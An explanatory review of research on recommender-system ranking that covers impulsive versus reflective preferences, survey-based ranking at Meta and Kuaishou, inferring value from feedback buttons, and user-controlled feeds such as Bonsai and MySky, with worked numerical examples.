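The algorithm depends on the assumption that the impulsive effect fades faster than the reflective one, so that β₁ is larger than β₂. In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. If a₁ and a₂ are equal, the impulsive effect is four times as strong as the reflective one immediately after a session. One unit of time later, the reflective effect is five times as strong as the impulsive one. This difference in timing lets the algorithm tell the two effects apart. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it can do so with enough data, provided that the two rates differ and the sessions are varied enough. When they set the two rates equal in a simulation, the estimates of the user's tastes were badly wrong.

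When the rates differed widely, ranking by the estimated considered tastes gave simulated users the highest value possible in that set-up. Ranking by a mixture of both tastes, which stood in for engagement, gave them about half as much, even when the two tastes conflicted only slightly. These results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but the data were entirely synthetic. In the test of fading rates, the algorithm learned one person's tastes from about a million sessions, which would take that person 280 years at ten sessions a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of similar users, which would provide more data but blur the differences between people.

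The proof also requires that the contents of a session don't depend on when the user visited before. This is hard to meet on a working platform because feeds adapt to the timing of earlier visits, for instance by showing someone who has been away for a week the posts she missed.

Habit is as serious a problem here as it is for ranking by retention. If a man opens an app on the bus every morning out of habit and gets little from it, the habit fades slowly, so the algorithm counts its effect as reflective value and recommends more of whatever built the habit. The mathematics can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but it is only an assumption that the slow one is good for him. Agarwal and colleagues state that they don't model long-term addictive use. They acknowledge that a user might keep returning while her long-term goals go unmet, but they expect return visits to be a better guide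 than engagement on average, citing earlier findings that value and retention are correlated.

Behaviour can also understate how much a video helped someone. Someone who watches one video on fixing a leaking tap, and fixes it, has no reason to come back for months. A system that measures a video's value by how soon viewers return would underrate that video.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compares sessions above and below nine length thresholds, from 2 to 38 minutes, and finds that people came back sooner after the longer sessions at every threshold. The comparison is observational, so this may only mean that keen users both stay longer and return sooner. Agarwal and colleagues would also expect impulse to produce quick returns. Still, the finding suggests that a platform can't use return visits as an independent check on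 time spent. The same study found that high volumes of shallow browsing were often a misleading sign of later retention, while saving items and exploring a subject in depth were among the best signs. This gives some support to the idea that different kinds of use have different lasting effects.

### Temptation, and the cost of resisting it

In the models so far, the user sees a stream of items and either stays or leaves. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) consider services such as Netflix, where she chooses what to watch. Their *Recommendation and Temptation* explains why a platform that knew exactly what was good for her still shouldn't simply recommend it. One of the three once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later.

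In their model each item has an enrichment score u, for what the user really gets from it, and a temptation score t, for its immediate appeal. She picks whichever option has the highest value of λu + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. Her options always include something off the platform. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the scores (again invented) are as follows:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
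|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Revising for an exam (off the platform) | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

If she would otherwise gamble, the science show is the better recommendation, because she would watch it and gain 5, whereas she would ignore the documentary and gamble. If she would otherwise revise, which is worth 9, the documentary is better because she would ignore it and revise instead of watching the science show. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, each time, the item that leads to the most enrichment given her likely reaction.

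In their simulations, this policy did better than ranking by clicks, by ratings or by enrichment alone. Where the alternatives off the platform were poor, however, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from something worse. This could explain why the subscriber who asked for documentaries cancelled after getting a screen full of them. A test with real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset also favoured the new policy, but the researchers had to simulate what users had seen and chosen, so the test is weak evidence of how people would react to such a service.

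Shirali (2025) asks in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* whether users could fix the problem themselves. In this version, system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 decides for how long. A user can teach the algorithm by refusing tempting items, but she gives up whatever she would have got from each one. If enough other users really prefer the tempting kind, refusing benefits her only if she plans far enough ahead. The closer the tempting item is in value to the one she wants, the further ahead she has to plan. If the item she wants is worth 10 to her and the tempting one is worth 8, she has to plan over 10/(10 − 8), or five, recommendations. If the tempting one is worth 9, she has to plan over ten.

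A button that signals disinterest reduces how far ahead a user must plan, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the tempting item keeps her attention twice as long as the other and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1, the horizon she needs in the first example falls from 5 to 3.5. Users who plan less far ahead than that still end up with the feed that serves the algorithm's objective.

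### Is the reflective self the real one?

All of these models need a standard for what is good for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and assign no value to the items she consumes after system 2 has lost interest. But somebody who scrolls through silly videos for an hour after work may be resting, though she may also be failing to control herself. The results depend on how those extra items are valued. In the earlier example of the feed with p = 0.9, a visit is worth −4. If each of the nine extra items gives her half as much as the time would have been worth elsewhere, the visit is worth +0.5 and she is right to come.

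Behaviour can also be deliberate, and temptation can affect what people say they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) holds that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially when there are a great many signals. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an experiment showing that people may change how they engage in order to influence later recommendations. It gives the example of a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song she likes for fear of getting too many others like it. An algorithm that treats her skip as dislike is wrong about her enjoyment but right about what she wants from the feed. Anwar and colleagues allow for temptation to influence ratings as well as choices, assuming only that it influences ratings less.

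Some behaviour reflects neither impulse nor value. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) lists six reasons a person might stop on a video for twelve seconds. For example, he may have enjoyed it, hated it, or thought it a waste of time but found it eye-catching, or his wife may have started talking to him. A model that attributes all viewing time to either impulse or value will misclassify the seconds when his wife was talking.

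Shirali's example of a music listener raises a different doubt. The listener wants calm music while she works, because songs by her favourite singer distract her, but in the evening she wants to hear the singer. Playing the singer conflicts with her aims at work, but that doesn't make her evening choice an impulse or her preference at work the real one. What she wants depends on what she is doing, and a platform could serve her better by finding out what that is than by deciding which preference to follow.

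The strongest reason to take unreflective behaviour seriously is that people sometimes learn from it. Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. A recommender that followed only her settled view of herself would have given her less evidence. Brown cautions that users seldom know why they see what they see. A man who concludes from his feed that he is bisexual might be getting those posts because of the neighbourhood he lives in. House's case still counts against treating every gap between behaviour and reflection as an error in the behaviour.

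What people choose on reflection can also misstate what they want. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, in which customers watched films in a different order from the one in which they had chosen them. The usual explanation is that temptation got in the way of a sound plan, but the plan itself may have been the mistake. Adding a film to a queue takes as little effort as ticking a survey box, and someone who adds a four-hour epic on Sunday may be too tired to enjoy it on Wednesday. The *Lawrence of Arabia* story doesn't fully support either side, because the film's owner did eventually watch it, on a fifteen-hour flight with nothing else to do. The wish to see it was real but depended on having that much free time.

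People can also mistake other people's wishes for their own, even when they deliberate slowly and carefully. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She followed a long-term plan and resisted distractions, but the career was never what she wanted. Brown nevertheless sides with the reflective self, and holds that a person is authentic when she acts on desires she endorses. But he accepts that she may have to construct those desires rather than find them by introspection. The lawyer begins to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself practising law. A platform that asks its users what they would ideally watch may likewise help create the preferences it records.

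## Turning survey answers into a ranking

A platform that wants to rank by its users' answers has to turn a small number of replies into a score for every user and every video. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how researchers at Meta did this, from the wording of one survey question to a live test in the video feed of a large social media platform. A revised version that Bakhshi and colleagues published in 2026 at ICWSM, a conference on social media research, makes more modest claims about long-term value.

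### Choosing the question

The Meta researchers compared three questions, each with a five-point answer scale. They put the questions to separate samples of users in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

| Name | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the user was to come back to the platform for more posts like this one | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | How far the video matched the user's interests | 58,872 |
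| Worth Your Time | Whether the video was worth the user's time | 76,263 |

Worth Your Time asks the user to judge the video, whereas Retentive Relevance asks her to predict her own behaviour. The second question draws on the theory of planned behaviour in psychology, which holds that people's intentions are good predictors of what they do.

Before the launch, the researchers interviewed eight Americans for about half an hour each and asked them to think aloud about the wording. Seven consistently distinguished the forecast question from the other two. Eight interviews can reveal a confusing phrase, but they can't show that people in 18 countries understood the translations in the same way.

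Other companies ask different questions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets users answer "uncertain" so that they don't have to guess. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* gives the example of the dating app Hinge, which asks people who have met offline how the date went. Hinge asks days after the recommendation, when the user knows how it turned out.

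YouTube asks users about single videos and about whole visits. Jonathan Stray said in a 2024 interview with Hendrix, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that YouTube asks whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading. Cunningham and colleagues reproduce a 2023 survey that lets users report problems with the YouTube homepage, such as too many clickbait videos or too few videos from new topics. A question about one video can't detect problems like these. Someone may be happy with each of ten guitar lessons but tired of the topic by the tenth. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own question.

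### Asking about skipped videos too

The Meta survey appeared at random points in the feed, whether the user had watched, liked or skipped the video. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, because Li and colleagues want answers based on a real viewing experience. Someone who skipped a video after one second can't say much about it, but this rule leaves out many of the videos that people liked least.

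Suppose a service shows 100 cooking videos and 100 gossip videos, and everybody answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Cooking | Gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Watched | 40 | 80 |
| Watched and satisfied | 30 | 48 |
| Skipped at once | 60 | 20 |
| Skipped and satisfied | 6 | 2 |
| Satisfaction among watched videos | 75% | 60% |
| Satisfaction among all videos shown | 36% | 50% |

Cooking leads in satisfaction by 15 points if the service asks only about watched videos, but gossip leads by 14 if it asks about every video shown. A ranking system has to score a video before the user watches or skips it, so the relevant figure is satisfaction among all videos shown. A platform that surveys only watched videos has to combine the answers with a separate prediction of skipping. Kuaishou can do this because its main model still learns from behaviour.

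Kuaishou collects very few survey answers. It shows the question on only about 0.5% of video views to avoid annoying people, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

### Correcting for who answers

The people who answer may differ from the people who ignore the question. Suppose a platform asks 5,000 heavy users and 5,000 light users about a video, and 4% of the heavy users and 1% of the light users respond. That gives 200 answers from heavy users and 50 from light users. If 80% of the heavy users' answers and 40% of the light users' answers are positive, the raw result is 180 out of 250, or 72%. But light users were half of the people asked and only a fifth of those who answered. To correct for this, each heavy user's answer should count for 25 people and each light user's answer for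 100, which lowers the result to 60%.

Bakhshi and colleagues do the same thing with more characteristics. They estimate each user's probability of answering from age group, region, time on the platform and level of activity. Their method, the covariate balancing propensity score, sets these probabilities so that the weighted respondents resemble the whole group. After weighting, respondents differed from the whole group by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every characteristic. They also trimmed extreme probabilities so that a few unusual respondents would not dominate the result.

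Weighting can correct only for differences the platform has measured. If satisfied light users are more likely to answer than irritated ones, giving every light user's answer four times the weight does not reduce that bias.

### Predicting everyone else's answers

The next step is to train a survey prediction model on these answers. Bakhshi and colleagues count "likely" and "very likely" as positive, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. They drop the neutral answers because including them made the model worse at separating the other two groups.

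Leaving out neutral answers changes what the predictions mean. If 40 out of 100 users say they are likely to return for more, 10 say they are unlikely to and 50 are neutral, the model learns from 40 positive answers and 10 negative ones. It will predict 0.8 for such a video, though only 40% of users answered positively.

The model is a logistic regression, which adds up the evidence and converts the total into a probability:

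p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the user or the video, each w is a weight that the model learns from the survey answers, and b is a constant. The inputs include the platform's existing predictions of engagement, details of the video, the user's recent activity and signs of negative feedback.

In an invented example, z = −0.5 + 6 × P(like) − 4 × P(skip). A video with a 20% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a skip has a z of 0.3 and a predicted probability of 0.57. A video with a 5% chance of a like and a 50% chance of a skip has a z of −2.2 and a predicted probability of 0.10. The survey answers mainly determine how much weight the system gives to a predicted like or skip. If two videos have identical inputs, the model gives them the same prediction, even if users would answer differently about them.

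Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Facebook's short videos, built on the question about interests. A small model uses the main system's predictions to estimate whether a video matches the user's interests. It was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rule of thumb it replaced. Users agreed with 63.2% of the matches it predicted, up from 48.3%.

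YouTube has used a deep neural network for the same purpose since at least 2019, according to a paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Several platforms at their workshop had found that a single prediction model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics, so a platform may need to collect more survey answers on the subjects where its model is weak.

Kuaishou has a further problem. It retrains its ranking model continuously on data in which views outnumber survey answers by more than ten thousand to one, so the answers would ordinarily have little effect. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey its own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data cannot change. They then use direct preference optimisation, a training method borrowed from language models, to push the main model towards ranking videos that satisfied people above videos that didn't. Removing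 the separate parameters reduced performance more than removing any other part of the design.

### Adding the prediction to the score

In the first section's example, the survey prediction was one more term in a weighted sum. Bakhshi and colleagues use thresholds instead:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

A video gets a fixed boost if its predicted probability is above 0.76. If the probability is below 0.38, the video gets a demotion equal to a constant times the difference between 0.38 and the probability. Between the two thresholds, its score doesn't change.

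Suppose the boost is 0.08 and the demotion constant is 0.5 (both invented, as are the scores):

| Video | Base score | Prediction | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.30) = −0.04 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.55 | None | 0.95 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.08 | 0.98 |

Video C moves from last place to first. Video B drops to third, below A, although the model predicts that the user will like B more than A.

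A weighted sum would never produce this order. If the platform added w times the prediction to each base score, the order would be A, B, C for any w below 0.2 and C, B, A for any w above it. The thresholds let the platform act on confident predictions and ignore middling ones, but they also mean that a small change in a prediction can abruptly change the ranking. With a prediction of 0.75 instead of 0.80, C would get no boost and would stay last.

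The researchers chose the thresholds based on how often the model was right. Above 0.76, about 80% of its positive predictions were correct. Below 0.38, about 60% of its negative predictions were correct. This higher error rate may be why the demotion starts at zero and grows as the prediction falls, while the full boost applies as soon as the prediction passes 0.76.

The size of the boost matters as much as the threshold. With a boost of 0.05 instead of 0.08, C would reach 0.95 and A would stay first. Bakhshi and colleagues treat both constants as settings to tune.

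An adjustment at the last stage can only reorder videos that earlier stages have selected. If a user loves restoring old clocks but the system never fetches clock videos, even a perfect survey model at the last stage can't show her any. Meta therefore also uses its interest model early in the Reels pipeline, where it revises the system's estimate of each user's interests and brings in more videos that match them. The company says the feed now contains more niche videos and fewer that are merely popular.

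### What the Meta study found

Bakhshi and colleagues first tested whether answers helped to predict who would come back the next day. They counted a user as returning only if she watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The starting model already knew her last 28 days of activity, what she had done that day, how she had reacted to the video and some background facts. They then added her answer to one of the three questions:

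| Information given to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the forecast question made a statistically significant difference. Among users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

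A five-point gain in accuracy is large for one question, but it comes from the user's real answer. The ranking system has only a predicted answer, which contains less information.

The gain may also reflect differences between users more than differences between videos. Suppose two people see the same dance clip. One opens the app every evening and says she is very likely to return. The other is about to go on holiday and says he is unlikely to. Both are right, but the clip did not affect whether they returned. The activity records account for some of these differences, but people know things about their plans that no record shows. An answer can therefore predict a return without showing that the video caused it.

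The live test is better evidence on that point. For 14 days, some users saw a feed with the boosts and demotions while others kept the existing one. The main changes, largest first, were:

| Measure | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Presses of "not interested" | −2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Signs of negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| How often users skipped | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
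| How often users liked a video | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 ± 0.039 |
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |

The study's note gives the units as percentage points, but the column heading in the original gives a percentage change. Sessions per user is a count, so only a percentage change makes much sense for it. If that is the unit, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about one extra time a year. No individual user would notice an effect that small, but a company with hundreds of millions of users may care about it.

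The interval for sessions runs from 0.004 to 0.056, barely excluding zero. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns of a "winner's curse" in such tests, in which a company that runs many experiments and picks the successful ones tends to overestimate their effects because some succeeded partly by luck. A result this close to zero is especially prone to this. The published list contains only statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show which measures didn't change significantly.

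The fall in complaints is more convincing. People reported fewer videos and pressed "not interested" less often, and these effects are many times larger than the change in sessions. But part of the fall may come from the model's inputs, which include signs of negative feedback that a platform could use without a survey. To isolate the survey's effect, Meta would have to compare this feed with one that used the same inputs but no survey.

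### Asking users whether they will come back

The question that Meta's researchers favoured asks users to forecast their own retention, which Cunningham describes as company leaders' main goal.

Survey answers add information that behavioural data lacks. For example, a person who reads a furious argument to the end and feels worse for it can report being unlikely to return for more, which a system that measures only reading time would miss.

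But another man expects to come back tonight for more celebrity gossip, even though he wishes he had the willpower to stay away. He honestly answers "very likely", so he gets more gossip. A ranking built on this question can therefore serve a user's stated expectation while working against his ideal preference.

"Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to asking what was good for the user, but in the retention test the answers didn't help predict next-day visits beyond what the platform already knew. That doesn't make it a bad question. If a company keeps only the questions that predict retention, it will discard any whose answers diverge from retention, and those answers could show that people keep returning to something they don't value. People also disagree about who should choose the question.

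The 2026 version of the study makes narrower claims about value than the 2025 version. The 2025 version concluded that systems of this kind could align with users' "long-term interests and values", which the 2026 version changed to "stated interests and values". The 2026 version also says the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects", and it lists retention at the expense of well-being among the risks.

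### What survey ranking earns a platform

Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2024 that five of the seven platforms at their workshop were already using item-level surveys. Several platforms said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys had shown no such link, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on whether the company measured retention by views or by sessions. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that using survey answers in ranking helps retention, but they knew of no clear public evidence for this.

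Companies have since published some:

| | Retentive Relevance | Facebook Reels | Kuaishou (two parts of the service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Sessions +0.030 | Improved; no figure | +0.042% and +0.043% |
| Engagement | Like rate +0.169 | Total engagement +5.2% | Watch time +0.563% and +0.456% |
| Answers to the survey | Not among the listed results | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | "Satisfied" +0.929% and +0.531%, "dissatisfied" −0.652% and −1.129% |

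The Kuaishou test by Li and colleagues lasted seven days and covered 5.1% of the main traffic. The Reels test included over 10 million users. In all three tests, survey answers improved without a loss of engagement, which counts against the idea that companies must trade one for the other. However, these are published successes, and companies have little reason to publish results from a survey model that lost money.

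Meta reports that the Reels system improved retention, even though it uses the same question as Interest Matching, which did not improve predictions of next-day visits in the other Meta study. Both findings can be true. A person's answer about interests may not help much in predicting whether they will return tomorrow, while a feed that matches interests better still brings a few more people back. If so, platforms should judge questions by the feeds they produce rather than by how well the answers predict retention.

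Selection may also explain part of the agreement between surveys and engagement. Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire by confirming that satisfied viewers engaged with the video more than usual and dissatisfied viewers less. This is a reasonable way to catch random tapping. But they ran the survey because behaviour is a noisy and biased measure of satisfaction, and a questionnaire accepted because its answers agree with behaviour is less likely to correct for that noise and bias.

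Even when a ranking model is built on survey answers, its "satisfaction" results may measure engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a way to reduce bias in satisfaction data and tests it for seven days on top of Kuaishou's survey-based model. It reports significant gains on a set of "user satisfaction metrics". These metrics are retention, time in the app, watch time, views, likes, follows, forwards and comments, not users' answers about whether they were satisfied.

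All of these tests are short, and the effect of a ranking change can reverse later, as it did in the workshop's Facebook and YouTube cases. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but that most don't keep a comparison group for longer than a business quarter. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

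Surveys take effort to write and test, the answers are noisy, and frequent interruptions annoy people. For these reasons, the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls their use in recommendation "far from pervasive", and finds that companies often use them to gauge general sentiment rather than for ranking. This differs from the workshop's five out of seven partly because the workshop drew on large platforms whose staff were interested enough in the subject to attend, while the institute surveyed a wider market.

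Pinterest, the image-sharing service, surveys people about qualities such as inspiration and personal relevance, and uses the answers to evaluate new ranking models before launch and to diagnose problems. Survey answers can influence a feed this way even if the ranking formula contains no survey term, because they help the company decide which formula to adopt. Comparing average answers between two versions of the feed also requires fewer answers than predicting what each user would say about each image.

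Platforms may also use surveys for reasons unrelated to retention. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A survey can make demoting posts easier to defend, since the company can point to what users said about them.

### Using a button in place of a survey

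A platform can also infer what users value from a control they already have. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using data from millions of Twitter users. They assumed that a person either values each tweet she sees or doesn't, and that nobody can observe this directly. They then chose the "See less often" button as their anchor, the one action whose meaning they were willing to assume. They assumed that people almost never value a tweet on which they press it.

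An invented example shows how one rare action can help interpret the others. Suppose people value half of the tweets they see, and press the button on 1% of all tweets they see but never on one they value. They then press it on 2% of the tweets they don't value. Suppose they also press it on 0.8% of the tweets they click and 0.2% of the tweets they retweet. If the 2% rate for unvalued tweets holds in both groups, then 40% of the clicked tweets and 10% of the retweeted ones are unvalued, so a retweet is much better evidence of value than a click.

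The assumption that people value half of all tweets is arbitrary. If they value only a fifth, the press rate for unvalued tweets is 1.25%, and the unvalued shares become 64% for clicks and 16% for retweets, but the order stays the same. Milli and colleagues make the same point about their own starting assumption, which they set at one half.

The real calculation is harder because the chance of a press can depend on what else the user did. To deal with this, Milli and colleagues compare tweets that Twitter recommended at random with tweets that its algorithm chose, and assume that people value more of the second group. Suppose they value 30% of the random tweets and 60% of the chosen ones, and click on 8% and 11% respectively. Two equations then give the click rates for valued tweets (a) and unvalued tweets (b):

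0.3a + 0.7b = 0.08

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.11

The solution is a = 15% and b = 5%, so people click on valued tweets three times as often as on others. If they value only 50% of the chosen tweets, the same overall click rates give 18.5% and 3.5%, a ratio of more than five. The result therefore depends heavily on a figure the researchers have to supply. They call the method a rough heuristic and warn that if the algorithm has learned to attract clicks, its tweets will get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

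On Twitter's data, the model ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger evidence than a click. It also learned what combinations of actions imply about value, which a weighted sum cannot do. Milli and colleagues assessed the model by the standards social scientists apply to measures of things like personality or political ideology. They didn't judge it by engagement, because they had built it on the premise that engagement and value differ. The study therefore doesn't show whether a feed ranked by the model would keep users or please them.

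The ranking depends on what people mean when they press "See less often". A woman who found a long report about flooding in her hometown worth her time might well press it because one such report was enough. The model would then count the report as one she hadn't valued.

Such buttons can still be useful even though people rarely press them. In a 2022 Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook ranked posts using a model trained to predict dislikes from signals such as the small X in the corner of each post, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

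## The case for letting users set the ranking themselves

Some designers think a service should do what its users ask. A user would state a standing wish, such as more local news and fewer disaster videos, and the ranking would follow it until she changed it. Milli and colleagues instead used Twitter users' "See less often" requests as data about which tweets people value, and Meta and Kuaishou treat survey answers in much the same way.

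If users set the ranking themselves, nobody has to infer what they ideally want. A survey model gives two users the same prediction if their records look alike, even if they want different things, whereas an instruction applies only to the user who gave it. An instruction can also describe a whole feed, as when someone asks for no more than two guitar lessons a day. And users can decide for themselves how far their considered wishes should override their impulses, which Kleinberg and colleagues settle by assumption in their models.

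### Written instructions

*Bonsai* presents a system, built by researchers at Princeton, that turns a user's written description into a feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. If a user writes that she wants quantum computing research and no outrage, a language model converts this into a list of sources (accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds) and a list of things to include or limit. She can edit both lists. The system collects up to 100 posts from the past 96 hours for each source and checks for new ones every half hour.

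The language model then scores every post from 0 to 10 against her instructions. Posts she would strongly prefer get 8 to 10, posts she would prefer get 5 to 7, and posts her instructions don't cover get 3 or 4. Posts she wants to see less often get 1 or 2, and the system drops anything that scores 0.

To order the rest, the system makes three lists, by relevance, recency and popularity. A post earns points for its place in each list, and the user chooses how much each list counts. In this invented example, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none:

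| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Total if relevance counts for 80% | Total if all count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New research paper | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| Conference news | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Joke about qubits | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.33 |

The paper ranks first under one setting and last under the other. Popularity means likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies. A user who gives it a high weight therefore brings engagement back into her ranking, though it is other people's engagement and she chose to include it.

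The researchers asked seven annotators to compare 420 posts from 14 of these feeds with the users' instructions. The annotators judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant. They said the system should have excluded another 7%, or about two posts in a feed of 30, because the user had asked not to see them.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried the system for 6 to 25 days in the summer of 2025. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which included an instruction to filter something out. One participant had enjoyed a scholar's academic posts but not his posts about football, and had found keyword blocking too crude to separate them. Another was glad to be able to like a post without worrying that the feed would fill with similar ones.

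Only four of the fifteen participants kept refining their feeds and found the effort worthwhile. Five made a few edits and stopped because the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either gave up or built a different one. One of the six had asked for posts by people living nearby, but the system had no data on where anyone lived. Another participant was happy with the filtering but also wanted the feed to learn from behaviour, and admitted to wanting more control while staying lazy.

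### Sliders over the pipeline

MySky, another Bluesky feed, lets the user set the weights directly. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a settings panel in which 30% of the candidate posts are from accounts the user follows, 20% are posts those accounts liked, 25% are from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% are popular on the network. Raising one share lowers the others. The panel also has sliders for how engaging, constructive and political the posts should be, and penalties for repeated authors and topics.

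The engagement score is the usual prediction of whether a user will like, share or reply to a post. The constructiveness score rises with signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and falls with scapegoating, generalisation, moral outrage and toxicity (Tech and Social Cohesion, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*, 2026), though an angry post can still score well on it.

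Suppose an argument scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.3 for constructiveness, while an explainer scores 0.4 and 0.6. With both weights at 0.5, the argument leads by 0.55 to 0.50. If the user keeps the engagement weight at 0.5 and raises the constructiveness weight above about 0.67, the explainer leads. A platform that adds a survey term to its formula does the same calculation, except that here the user picks the weight. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" that shows where each post came from and how much each component contributed to its position, so the user can see why the argument came first before changing any weights.

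MySky still relies on behaviour. It needs a record of the user's likes to find posts and predict engagement, and the user states how much that record should count.

Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, reported over 60,000 daily users in August. That is a lot for a research project and shows demand for the feed. But the figure includes everyone who opens the feed, even people who have never adjusted a slider, so it is weak evidence of demand for the controls.

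### Ranking by named values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users weight human values such as caring, tradition and achievement, using the same kind of 19-value list as the Stanford survey of X users. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight.

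Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A neighbour's post about a fundraiser scores 5 for caring, for a total of 5. A colleague's post announcing a promotion and thanking her team scores 6 for achievement and 3 for caring, for a total of 6. A manager's post boasting about firing half a department scores 4 for achievement and 5 for power, for a total of −3.

The scoring gives a post 0 on a value both when the post is unrelated to that value and when it contradicts it. A post mocking old customs therefore gets the same 0 for tradition as a photograph of a cat. A user who wants more tradition in her feed has no way to rank the mocking post below the cat photograph.

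Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether 141 American users of X could recognise the value behind such a ranking. A questionnaire identified the values each participant held most strongly. For each of four trials, the researchers drew a fresh sample of about 270 posts from the participant's own For You feed. Participants saw two unlabelled feeds of these posts side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value, and chose the one they thought contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about 90% for caring but only 47% for respect (avoiding upsetting or harming others).

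In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, and those who moved several did so in 61.5%. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they actually recognised the feed in about 45% and 23% of trials respectively. Most of the drop came between one slider and several, and moving more made little further difference. Users who can't see the effect of their settings in the feed will struggle to correct them.

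Neither experiment asked people which feed they would rather read. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that the order of the value-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, and they conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero, so the figure shows that the two feeds differ but not which is closer to what people want.

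Among the participants who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between the settings they chose and their questionnaire answers was 0.39. What people value in life overlaps only partly with what they want to read. For example, a nurse who cares about other people may want jokes in the evening. This favours asking people what they want in their feed over inferring it from their values.

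### What the large platforms offer

On 13 October 2026, Meta launched controls that let Facebook users add or remove topics, or tell a chatbot what they want to see. Hutchinson (*Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026) reports that the controls cover both the main feed and Reels. When users click "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta says their recommendations then update in real time.

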